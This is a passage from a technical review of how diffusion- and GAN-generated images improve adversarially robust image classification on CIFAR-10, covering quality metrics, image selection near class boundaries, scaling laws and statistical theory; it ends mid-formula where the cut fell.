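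However, labels may account for part of FID's failure. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN don't take a class as an input, so the team labelled their images with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. The other four generators supplied their own labels. After ordinary training, all three sets labelled by the classifier gave higher clean accuracy than all four sets labelled by their generators. If the source of the labels made no difference, this would happen by chance only one time in 35. Among generators with the same source of labels, FID ranks only two pairs in the wrong order, E2GAN above WGAN-ALP and DiffBigGAN above NDA, and both pairs are neighbours in the ranking.

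Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the generator's own labels were better than a classifier's. The results may differ because EDM follows its class input more reliably than these GANs do.

ARC also ignores labels, yet it ranked the generators correctly, so labels can't be the only explanation. The correct ranking may be partly due to chance, because the last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other and the team didn't report how much robust accuracy varies between runs. The large differences are better evidence, and ARC ranks those correctly while FID doesn't. WGAN-ALP's images gave almost ten points more robust accuracy than DiffCrBigGAN's, despite an FID three times as high.

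ARC takes a lot of compute because each generator needs several adversarially trained discriminators. Training a small robust classifier on each generator's images and comparing their performance may take no more. ARC is perhaps more useful for explaining why some generators help more than others. Like a robust classifier, a robust discriminator can't use differences that an attack can erase. Such a discriminator can barely tell DDPM's images from real ones even at very small perturbation budgets, while it can still recognize GAN images at larger budgets.

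The choice of generator matters less when the training data also includes real images. If a fraction $p$ of the training distribution is real, the conditional Wasserstein distance to the real distribution is at most $1-p$ times the distance for generated images alone. This theorem assumes unlimited real images instead of a fixed 50,000, but the results of Gowal and colleagues fit it. When they mixed in real images at the best proportion for each generator, DDPM's lead over BigGAN fell from 15 points to less than five.

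### Selecting the best images

Another way to improve quality is to generate more images than necessary and throw away the worst. A robust discriminator can score each image by how recognizably artificial it is. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* scored six million DDPM images this way, sorted them into ten equal groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real images. Groups that looked more real gave better results, and robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups.

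The benefit in full training was much smaller. The team generated 15 million images, kept the ten million that looked most real, and compared them with ten million random ones:

| Network | Attack | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$ | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | $\ell_2$ | 77.1% | 77.8% |

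Each difference is small enough to be noise, but all four have the same sign. The effect is small partly because the selection removed only a third of the images, so the average quality didn't change much. A stricter selection would improve the average but require generating many more images, and it might reduce their variety.

Filtering by label helped even less. The team tried three classifiers with 98.5% to 99.0% accuracy on real test images, but the classifiers disagreed on up to 10% of the generated ones. Some of these images were poor or had wrong labels, and some were hard even for a person to classify. Discarding images on which two classifiers disagreed and neither was at least 90% confident added 0.1 points.

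Strict filtering by confidence could also remove useful images, since an image that a classifier is unsure about may lie near a class boundary. Generating more images seems at least as effective as selecting from them, since Wang and colleagues' five million unselected images did slightly better than their million selected ones.

### A scaling law that includes image quality

The benefit of better images also depends on how many there are and on the size of the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues put all three into one formula by adding two factors for FID to their scaling law for network size $N$ and number of images $D$:

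$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set. Larger networks reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but the third would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The fitted values are

$$A = 6.69,\quad a = 0.24,\quad B = 9.89,\quad b = 0.23,\quad E = 0.48,\quad r = -0.28,\quad s = 0.16$$

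The images came from seven generator settings. Five were EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps. The sixth was PFGM++, a physics-inspired generator with an FID of 1.76. The seventh had the best FID, 1.65, and used discriminator guidance, in which a discriminator helps steer the sampling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the formula to 40 training runs on images from this last generator, then fitted $r$ and $s$ to runs with 7, 10 and 20 EDM steps. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss for PFGM++ and 6-step EDM, which were not used in the fit. But the formula fitted poorly when they included the 5-step images.

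Since $s$ is positive, a worse FID raises the loss that no amount of computing can remove. A straight line fitted to their runs converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\, L$$

Putting the third term into this line gives a rough ceiling for each generator:

| Generator | FID | Remaining loss | Highest possible accuracy |
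|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 0.59 | 82% |
| Discriminator guidance | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Hypothetical perfect generator | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

By this estimate, the remaining flaws in the best generator lower accuracy by about six points in the long run. For comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, so there is room for improvement even with existing generators.

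The negative value of $r$ makes the second term smaller for worse images, which means that extra images help less when they are poor. According to the formula, increasing the number of images from 5 million to 100 million without changing the network raises accuracy by 8.1 points with the best generator but only by 6.0 with 7-step EDM. The difference between the two generators grows from 3.7 points to 5.8, so image quality matters more in large training runs than in small ones.

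For sets of fewer than about 330,000 images, the formula predicts that 7-step EDM would be better than discriminator guidance. This is probably an artefact of extrapolation, because the smallest sets used to fit the formula had five million images.

Image quality also affects how best to divide a computing budget between network size and number of images. When the images are poor, enlarging the network is a better use of extra computing than adding images. With the 5-step images, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of the budget and the best number of images as only the 0.27 power. For PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43.

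The best generators can now replace the real training images almost completely. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%. That is a percentage point higher than Wang and colleagues' best network, which trained on both real and generated images.

### The predicted limit of 90%

The 90% ceiling for a perfect generator is an extrapolation that depends on the formula used. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, in which poor images stop helping sooner. It fits all seven settings, including the 5-step images, and puts the remaining loss with a perfect generator at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%.

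An FID of zero is also a poor stand-in for a perfect generator, because a generator that returned the training images would score close to zero. Training on its images would give no more robustness than ordinary adversarial training, which reaches around 57% for a large network. The extrapolation makes sense only if generators keep improving as they have so far, without starting to copy the training images.

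The 90% ceiling is close to the rough estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. On the images that had fooled the network, people were right about 64% of the time. They did about 25 points better on the same images before the attack, so the attack caused most of their errors. In 39% of the 727 images that no longer showed a recognizable object of the right class, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most people made the same mistake as the network.

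The close match between the two estimates is probably partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on attacks designed for one network, and attacks on a more robust network would differ. But the human errors make a ceiling below 100% plausible, even with perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

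## Measurements near class boundaries

FID and ARC each give one score to a whole set of images. If generated images help mainly by filling the sparse regions where classes meet, the set's average quality matters less than the images it has in those regions. Several teams have tested parts of this idea, mostly by generating or choosing images nearer to a class boundary or farther from it.

### Why a margin needs more data

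A robust classifier has to keep its boundary at least one perturbation budget away from every likely image. Suppose an image is a single number. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 4, class B from 6 to 10, and an attacker may move an image by 0.8. Any boundary between 4 and 6 classifies every clean image correctly, but only a boundary between 4.8 and 5.2 also classifies every attacked image correctly.

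Suppose the training set has three images of each class, at 0.5, 1.8 and 2.6 for A and at 6.4, 7.9 and 9.3 for B. A simple learner puts the boundary halfway between the closest two images of opposite classes, at 4.5. This boundary classifies every clean image correctly, but an attacker can push every A image above 3.7 across it, which is 7.5% of the class. An extra A image at 3.8 would move the boundary to 5.1 and make the classifier fully robust, but one at 1.2 would not move it. An unrealistic A image at 4.6 would move the boundary too far, to 5.5, and let the attacker push 7.5% of class B across it instead.

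With random samples, this learner needs four images per class for a 95% chance of classifying every clean image correctly, and 28 per class for the same chance of classifying every attacked image correctly. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a similar example in two dimensions. Many lines separate the two classes, but only one has the full margin, and the few points at the edges of the classes determine that line.

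Real classes probably thin out gradually instead of stopping at an edge. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the densities of two equally common classes, with A on the left, the boundary $b$ that minimizes the robust error satisfies

$$p_A(b-\varepsilon) = p_B(b+\varepsilon)$$

The best ordinary boundary satisfies the same equation with $\varepsilon = 0$. Images are more common at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary than right at it, so a small error in the boundary's position reduces accuracy more under attack than without one.

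This can explain the gain from generated images only if some of them fall near class boundaries where the training set has gaps, have the right labels, and improve robustness more than the other generated images do.

### The distance between classes

A robust boundary is possible only if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. The usual perturbation budget is 0.031, so even the closest pair is nearly seven budgets apart, and two would be enough. On SVHN, the smallest distance was 0.094, about three budgets, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

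They also proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists if all possible images of different classes, not just those in the dataset, are at least $2r$ apart. This classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest possible image. An attack of size less than $r$ leaves the picture less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the label can't change.

Nobody has the full set of possible images, and when the data are sparse, the nearest training image is a poor substitute for the nearest possible image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from all other classes and still be closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. This supports denser coverage, because CIFAR-10 seems to have wide enough gaps between its classes but too few images to locate them.

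However, $\ell_\infty$ distance measures only the largest difference between corresponding pixel values. A distance of 0.212 means that the largest difference among the 3,072 values is 54 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is small for two unrelated photographs. Yang and colleagues also caution that their result concerns the images in the datasets, and that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear there. Bartoldson and colleagues' human test suggests that such pairs exist, since some attacks within the budget made a test image look like a different class to people.

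There seems to be no published check of whether generated images keep the same separation. A fair check would need sets of equal size, because a million images form 400 times as many pairs as 50,000, and some of the extra pairs will be closer by chance. Wrong labels could also make the separation look smaller, because a generated image of a frog labelled "truck" could be very close to a real image of a frog.

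### Are generated images hard or easy?

Training accuracy falls as the generated set grows. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some of EDM's images are hard to classify robustly, and that these images make the classifier more robust.

This is weak evidence, because repetition alone could explain it. Without generated images, the network trains on each real image 400 times and can memorize it. With 50 million generated images, it rarely repeats one and never uses most of them, so memorization can hardly raise its accuracy on them. Training accuracy would therefore fall even if generated images were slightly easier than real ones.

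Their main set of a million images also fits the boundary explanation poorly. Selecting it by an ordinary classifier's scores probably removed many images near class boundaries, yet the set raised robust accuracy by nine points over the early-stopped baseline. The most ambiguous images were evidently not necessary for most of that gain. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because an image that is easy for an ordinary classifier can still be close to a robust classifier's boundary.

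Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion, that generated images are easier to classify on average than real ones. They studied certified networks, which limit how fast the output can change. If $K$ is an upper bound on that rate, the network's answer $j$ is provably safe from any $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ when

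$$f_j(x) - \sqrt{2}\,K\varepsilon > f_i(x) \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the network's score for class $i$. The limit on $K$ makes these networks so inflexible that earlier versions couldn't even overfit CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably safely, at a budget of 36/255.

| Original share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
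|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 50% | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 33% | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 25% | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| 0% | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Hu and colleagues argue that their networks waste capacity on hard images, including outliers and images very close to the boundary. Adding generated images makes hard images a smaller share of the training data, which leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. If so, generated images help because few of them are near the boundary.

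Their only evidence that the generated images are easier is that training accuracy rises faster on them. Memorization distorts this comparison less than it does Wang and colleagues', because networks that underfit can't memorize much. But they had discarded the 20% of generated images that an ordinary classifier scored lowest, which may have made the remaining images easier. With EDM images, that filtering raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. They attribute the larger gain on CIFAR-100 to the removal of wrong labels, so it is weak evidence about hard images with correct labels. The filter also relied on data from outside CIFAR, since its classifier had been pretrained on 940 million other images.

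Lack of capacity may not be the full explanation, even for certified networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that making its network still larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, whereas a shortage of capacity should have eased as the network grew. *LipNeXt* used Hu and colleagues' generated images to counter the drop.

Generated images can be easier than real ones on average and still include many hard examples. Suppose, with hypothetical percentages, that 10% of real images and 4% of generated ones are near a class boundary. A million generated images would then include 40,000 near a boundary, compared with 5,000 in a real training set of 50,000. If real images made up 30% of each batch, only 5.8% of the batch would be near a boundary, but the network would see many more different boundary examples over the course of training. Average difficulty therefore doesn't determine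 how many hard examples the generated images add.

### Steering images away from the boundary

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, tried to make generated images of different classes easier to tell apart. Their reason comes from a model with two Gaussian classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The generated classes have the same spread but are centred at $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$, so a larger $c$ puts them further apart. A first classifier, trained on $n$ real examples in $d$ dimensions, labels the generated ones. The final classifier is the average of all examples, with the sign reversed for the second class. For suitable values of the spread and the budget, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% if the number of generated examples $\tilde n$ satisfies

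$$\tilde n \;\ge\; \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Doubling the separation halves the number of examples needed. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, a classifier trained on ten generated examples had a robust accuracy of 46.1% at $c = 0.5$, 65.6% at $c = 1$ and 76.0% at $c = 1.5$. Ten real examples gave 68.4%, so exaggerated examples can be better than real ones.

This result differs from the one-dimensional example, in which only the images nearest the boundary mattered, because the two classifiers have to learn different things. In the Gaussian model, the boundary always passes through the origin, so the classifier has to learn only the boundary's direction, which distant examples show more clearly. In the one-dimensional example, the direction is known and the classifier has to learn the position. A neural network has to learn both, along with the boundary's shape,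 so the theorem doesn't show that images near the boundary are unimportant.

At each sampling step of the diffusion model, Ouyang and colleagues add the gradient of a contrastive loss, which pushes an image's features away from those of other images in the same batch. The table shows robust accuracy for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Without generated images, the network scored 50.42%. DDIM is a faster way of sampling from a DDPM.

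| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM, guided | DDPM | DDPM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Guidance helped in five of the six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was 0.3 points. The standard deviations are between 0.06 and 0.28 points, so the effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than the six to nine points gained from ordinary generated images.

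The gain also probably did not come from separating the classes. The CIFAR-10 generator took no class as an input, so the guidance could push apart two frog images as well as a frog image and a truck image. When the team tried several contrastive losses on Gaussian data, only a version that used class labels pulled the classes apart. The others spread the samples of each class into a ring. The guidance on CIFAR-10 may therefore have mainly made the images more varied.

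The same team also tried three rules for selecting from their guided images. One kept the images on which an ordinary classifier was most confident. The other two kept the images with the largest loss gradients, which should be harder. One of these used the ordinary loss and the other used the robust loss.

| Images kept | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 53.91% | 55.79% | 56.84% |
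| Largest gradient, ordinary loss | 49.47% | 55.17% | 57.11% |
| Largest gradient, robust loss | 55.23% | 55.42% | 57.18% |

These scores are lower than those in the previous table, partly because the team used a stronger attack. At 200,000 and a million images, the rules differ by less than a point, which could easily be noise. At 50,000, the two rules that favour hard images differ by almost six points. Images that are hard for an ordinary classifier may often be defective or mislabelled, while those with a large robust loss may more often be good images near a boundary. If so, some of the disagreement about hard images comes from using "hard" for both kinds.

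### Choosing images near the boundary

*Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019) trained a GAN to produce images near the class boundary, on the grounds that such images represent almost all the directions an attack could take.

The closest test of the idea with diffusion images comes from Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. They started with a million DDPM images and asked how many a WRN-28-10 really needs. Their best selection method has four steps:

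1. Train an ordinary classifier on the real images and record the activity of its second-to-last layer for every generated image.
2. Group these features into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres.
3. For each image, compute $d_2 - d_1$, the difference between its distances to the second-closest and closest centres. A small difference means that the image lies between two clusters.
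4. Combine images that have small differences with others farther from the boundary.

They also fine-tuned the DDPM to produce such images directly by adding the average of $d_2 - d_1$ to its training loss. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network scored 49.2% without generated images and 58.4% with all one million of them.

| Generated images used | Random | Least confident | Between clusters, selected | Between clusters, generated directly |
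|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.6% | 50.7% | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| 100,000 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 200,000 | 54.2% | 55.0% | 57.2% | 57.4% |

At every size, images between clusters gave about three points more than random ones, and both ways of obtaining them worked equally well. This is the best evidence that images near the boundary are more useful than average. They also sped up training. After 100 passes, the network had reached 57.2% with the 200,000 selected images and 55.9% with the full million.

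The best mixture of 200,000 generated images had 40% near a class boundary and 60% farther away. Ghosh and colleagues explain that too many boundary images cause overfitting. In a test on SVHN with fewer extra images, all real photographs, the best proportion near the boundary was 60%.

No selected subset beat the full set of a million images. Random sampling apparently supplies enough images near the boundary if the set is large and training is long, so selection mainly saves time. Ghosh and colleagues' random baseline may also be weak. Ouyang and colleagues reached 58.28% with 200,000 ordinary DDPM images, about a point more than Ghosh and colleagues reached with the same number of selected ones. Ouyang and colleagues also started about a point higher without generated images (50.42% against 49.2%), but random images added 7.9 points in their training, compared with 5.0 in Ghosh and colleagues'.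 The advantage of boundary images might shrink with a better training recipe.

Selection worked just as well on real photographs. Training with 100,000 of the 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images gave a robust accuracy of 57.8% when the photographs were selected and 54.2% when they were random. The results are therefore better evidence about which extra images are useful than about what a generator contributes.

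Steering images toward the boundary and steering them away from it both helped, but the gains from steering toward it were about ten times as large. The comparison is loose because Ghosh and colleagues kept many images far from the boundary, and Ouyang and colleagues' guidance may not have moved images away from it at all. If the two teams located the boundary at all, they did so with the features of ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier's boundary can be very close to an image that is far from any other class, which is why adversarial examples exist.

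### The missing measurement

A direct test would measure how far real and generated images are from the boundary of a robust classifier. The classifier should be adversarially trained without generated images, and the real images should come from the test set, so that it has trained on neither set. AutoAttack's FAB component could measure the distance for each image. People would need to check the labels of the images closest to the boundary, because a frog mislabelled as a truck would otherwise look like a truck that is hard to classify. The test would show whether a smaller share of generated images than real ones lies near the boundary, as Hu and colleagues' account suggests, and whether a million generated images still include more such images in total.

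The second half of the test is to sort the generated images by this distance and train separate classifiers without the closest images, the farthest images or a random group of the same size. The classifiers would need the same number of distinct images, share of original images, label accuracy and training length. If coverage near boundaries explains the gain, removing the closest images should reduce robustness most, mainly on test images near the gaps they leave. No published experiment appears to have done this. It would take a few ordinary training runs and far less computing than the record-setting networks needed.

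## Statistical theory: what robust training can gain from resampled data

The generated images all derive from 50,000 photographs that the classifier also had, so by the data-processing inequality they add no information about the world beyond what those photographs contain. Statistical theory can still explain a gain, partly because a generator may make better use of the photographs than adversarial training does, and partly because a robust classifier needs information about images that an ordinary classifier does not.

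### What the inequality limits

The inequality limits the best possible learner. If a procedure already made perfect use of the training set $T$, the generated set $S$ couldn't improve it, because the procedure could run the generator itself. Adversarial training on 50,000 images doesn't make perfect use of them, since adding CutMix, which only rearranges pieces of the same images, improves it by about three points.

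The recipe with generated images also starts from only $T$ and random numbers. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using the same data, and the data-processing inequality doesn't imply that either is better.

The generator contributes computation and assumptions. A diffusion model's design favours some kinds of image over others before it has seen any data, a preference statisticians call a prior. Mutual information measures how much the data would differ from one possible world to another. The network's design is the same in all of them, so it adds zero bits, however well it suits photographs.

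A chemistry experiment shows the benefit and its limit in a simpler setting. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) trained a DDPM on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion and used its samples to estimate the statistics of an energy gap. The estimates were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation. Sampling error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so the generator cut the error by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.2. Beyond a certain number of synthetic samples, the error stopped falling. The gain presumably comes from the model smoothing out random fluctuations in the short simulation, since the synthetic samples can't add new information.

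Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, take a stricter view. They argue that synthetic data improve a model only when an external signal $E$, such as a proof checker or a fixed judge, carries information that the training data lack:

$$I(\text{world}; E \mid T) > 0$$

The CIFAR-10 recipe doesn't meet this condition, because the generator and the labelling classifier both come from $T$, yet it still adds six to nine points of robust accuracy. The inequality limits how much information a model can contain, and a model far below that limit can improve without raising it. Li and colleagues mainly discuss language models, and their argument fits repeated self-training better, where the same model generates the data and is trained on them. That process adds no second set of assumptions, and the model's errors build up from round to round.

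### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information assumes unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has as much of it as the plain text, because someone with enough computing power could decrypt the message, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can reach:

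$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty, with $\varnothing$ standing for no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing the data can increase the usable information. Suppose $X$ is the result of two fair coin tosses and $Y$ is 1 if they differ. The tosses determine $Y$, so the mutual information is one bit. But a logistic regression on the two tosses can do no better than chance, so the usable information for that class of predictors is zero. Computing whether the tosses differ in advance, and using the result as the input, raises it to one bit.

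In the examples of Xu and colleagues, processing changes a predictor's input, while a generator changes the training set and leaves the test images alone. To apply their idea to generated images, one has to treat adversarial training itself as the limited reader, for which $T$ and $S$ together are easier to learn from than $T$ alone. This removes the contradiction, but it mostly restates the experimental result and doesn't predict which generators will help.

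Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much a limited learner can absorb from a dataset. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the learner can find. The other term measures what still looks random to the learner. Random noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other. A simple repeating pattern also has almost none.

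Their experiment with cellular automata shows that computation can create structure in this sense. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Given the starting row, language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produced regular patterns that the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produced rows that looked random, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, the models kept improving during training, which indicates high epiplexity. The three programs are similarly short and have the same running time, so the same amount of computation can yield a lot of learnable structure or none.

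A diffusion model could add learnable structure to a training set in the same way, but Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. For example, the classifier trained only on BigGAN images learned plenty of structure, but much of it didn't help to classify photographs. No one appears to have measured the epiplexity of generated CIFAR-10 images.

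### Label cost and generator cost

A theory of generated images has to connect the errors of the generator with the errors of the robust classifier. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, do this for linear and logistic regression, under attacks limited in the $\ell_2$ norm. There are $n_1$ real examples and $n_2$ generated inputs, and training has two stages:

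1. Fit an ordinary model to the real examples. Call its weights $\hat\theta_0$. Use it to label the generated inputs, adding random noise in regression or drawing the label from the predicted probabilities in classification.
2. Train adversarially on all $n_1 + n_2$ examples. Call the resulting weights $\tilde\theta_\varepsilon$.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the true model, which produces the real labels, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the weights that minimize average loss under attack. These generally differ, as the example below shows. The labeller estimates $\theta_0$, while robust training estimates $\theta_\varepsilon$.

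Theorem 1 gives the excess risk, meaning how much higher the average loss under attack is with $\tilde\theta_\varepsilon$ than with $\theta_\varepsilon$. When $n_1$ is large, it is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_\varepsilon\big\|^2_{C_\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_\varepsilon - \tilde\theta_\varepsilon \approx e_{\text{label}} + e_{\text{gen}}$$

where $C_\varepsilon$ is the curvature of the average loss at $\theta_\varepsilon$, and $\|a\|^2_C$ means $a^\top C a$. The two errors are

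$$e_{\text{label}} = \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\, C_\varepsilon^{-1} M_\varepsilon\, (\hat\theta_0 - \theta_0)$$

$$e_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{n_1+n_2}\, C_\varepsilon^{-1} \sum_{(x,y) \in T \cup S} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\varepsilon(x, y, \theta_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\ell_\varepsilon$ is the loss under attack, and $M_\varepsilon$ measures how much its average slope at $\theta_\varepsilon$ changes when the weights that produce the labels change. In the second formula, each generated input has the label the true model would give it.

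The label term, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|e_{\text{label}}\|^2_{C_\varepsilon}$, is the loss due to the labeller's mistakes. The generator term, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|e_{\text{gen}}\|^2_{C_\varepsilon}$, is the loss due to having the wrong inputs or too few of them. A cross term makes up the rest. The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the training loss is zero at $\tilde\theta_\varepsilon$. At $\theta_\varepsilon$ the slope is usually not zero, because some labels are wrong and the gradients don't quite cancel. Dividing the slope at $\theta_\varepsilon$ by the curvature gives the distance between $\theta_\varepsilon$ and $\tilde\theta_\varepsilon$.

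Under the true distribution, the gradients at $\theta_\varepsilon$ average to zero. With unlimited samples from a perfect generator, the generator term is therefore zero and only the label term remains. With an imperfect generator, the gradients may not average to zero, however many samples are drawn. Like the Wasserstein bound behind ARC, this result relates robustness to the distance between real and generated images, but here only differences that affect the gradient matter.

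### Why the attack matters

With no attack, generated data do nothing in this model. The loss in linear regression is then $(x^\top\theta - x^\top\theta_0 - \text{noise})^2$, in which $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ play the same role with opposite signs. So $M_0 = -C_0$, and with unlimited samples from a perfect generator

$$\tilde\theta_0 - \theta_0 \approx \hat\theta_0 - \theta_0$$

The final model has the same errors as the labeller. For example, if we fit a line to some points, use it to label a million new points, and fit a second line to those, the second line is the same as the first.

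Under attack, the symmetry is gone. An attacker who can move the input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, so the loss becomes

$$\big(|x^\top\theta - y| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

The attack depends on the weights of the model being trained, $\theta$, and not on the weights that produced the labels, $\theta_0$. This makes the loss more sensitive to $\theta$ than to $\theta_0$, so the labeller's errors matter relatively less. Plain adversarial training is harder because it must estimate $\theta_\varepsilon$ directly from $n_1$ noisy examples whose noise the attack amplifies, whereas the labeller learned from clean examples.

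Suppose a model has one input, and the input variance, the true weight and the noise variance are all 1. With no attack, the excess risk due to the labels equals the total excess risk of plain adversarial training. The formulas put it at about 88% of that total at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and about 59% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With a perfect generator there is no other source of excess risk, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the generated data remove about two fifths of plain adversarial training's excess risk. Xing and colleagues found the same trend in simulations.

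### The robust answer depends on the inputs

The labels alone determine the best ordinary model, but the best robust model also depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, uses an exact formula for the average loss under attack. Including the constant $\sigma^2$, it is

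$$D^2 + 2c\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|\,D + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2, \qquad D^2 = (\theta-\theta_0)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\theta_0) + \sigma^2$$

with $c = \sqrt{2/\pi}$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma(\theta_0 - \theta) = \lambda\theta$ for some number $\lambda$ that is positive under attack, and therefore

$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated, this multiplies each true weight by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the variance of the corresponding input. An attack easily overwhelms an input that varies little, like the fine texture of photographs, so the robust model relies less on it.

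Suppose two inputs have variances 1 and 0.1, the true weights are $(1, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The ordinary weights are $(1, 1)$ whatever the variances are, but the robust weights are $1/1.1 = 0.91$ and $0.1/0.2 = 0.50$. If the learner wrongly estimates the second variance as 0.05 and $\lambda$ stays the same, it will choose $0.05/0.15 = 0.33$ for the second weight and lose robustness, even though all its labels are correct.

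The mistake has a fairly small effect here. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, $\lambda = 0.1$ corresponds to a budget of about 0.21, and the wrong second weight raises the loss under attack by a little over 1%. Using the ordinary weights $(1, 1)$ would raise it by about 12%. The mistake could have a larger effect with thousands of inputs, many of them with small variances to estimate.

Xing and colleagues also prove that this dependence is unavoidable. Suppose the true weights have length at most $b$. Then for any method whatsoever, the worst-case excess risk is at least a constant times the larger of

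$$\inf_{\hat\theta_0}\sup_{\theta_0}\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_0 - \theta_0\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon^2 b^2\, \inf_{\hat\Sigma}\sup_{\Sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\|^2$$

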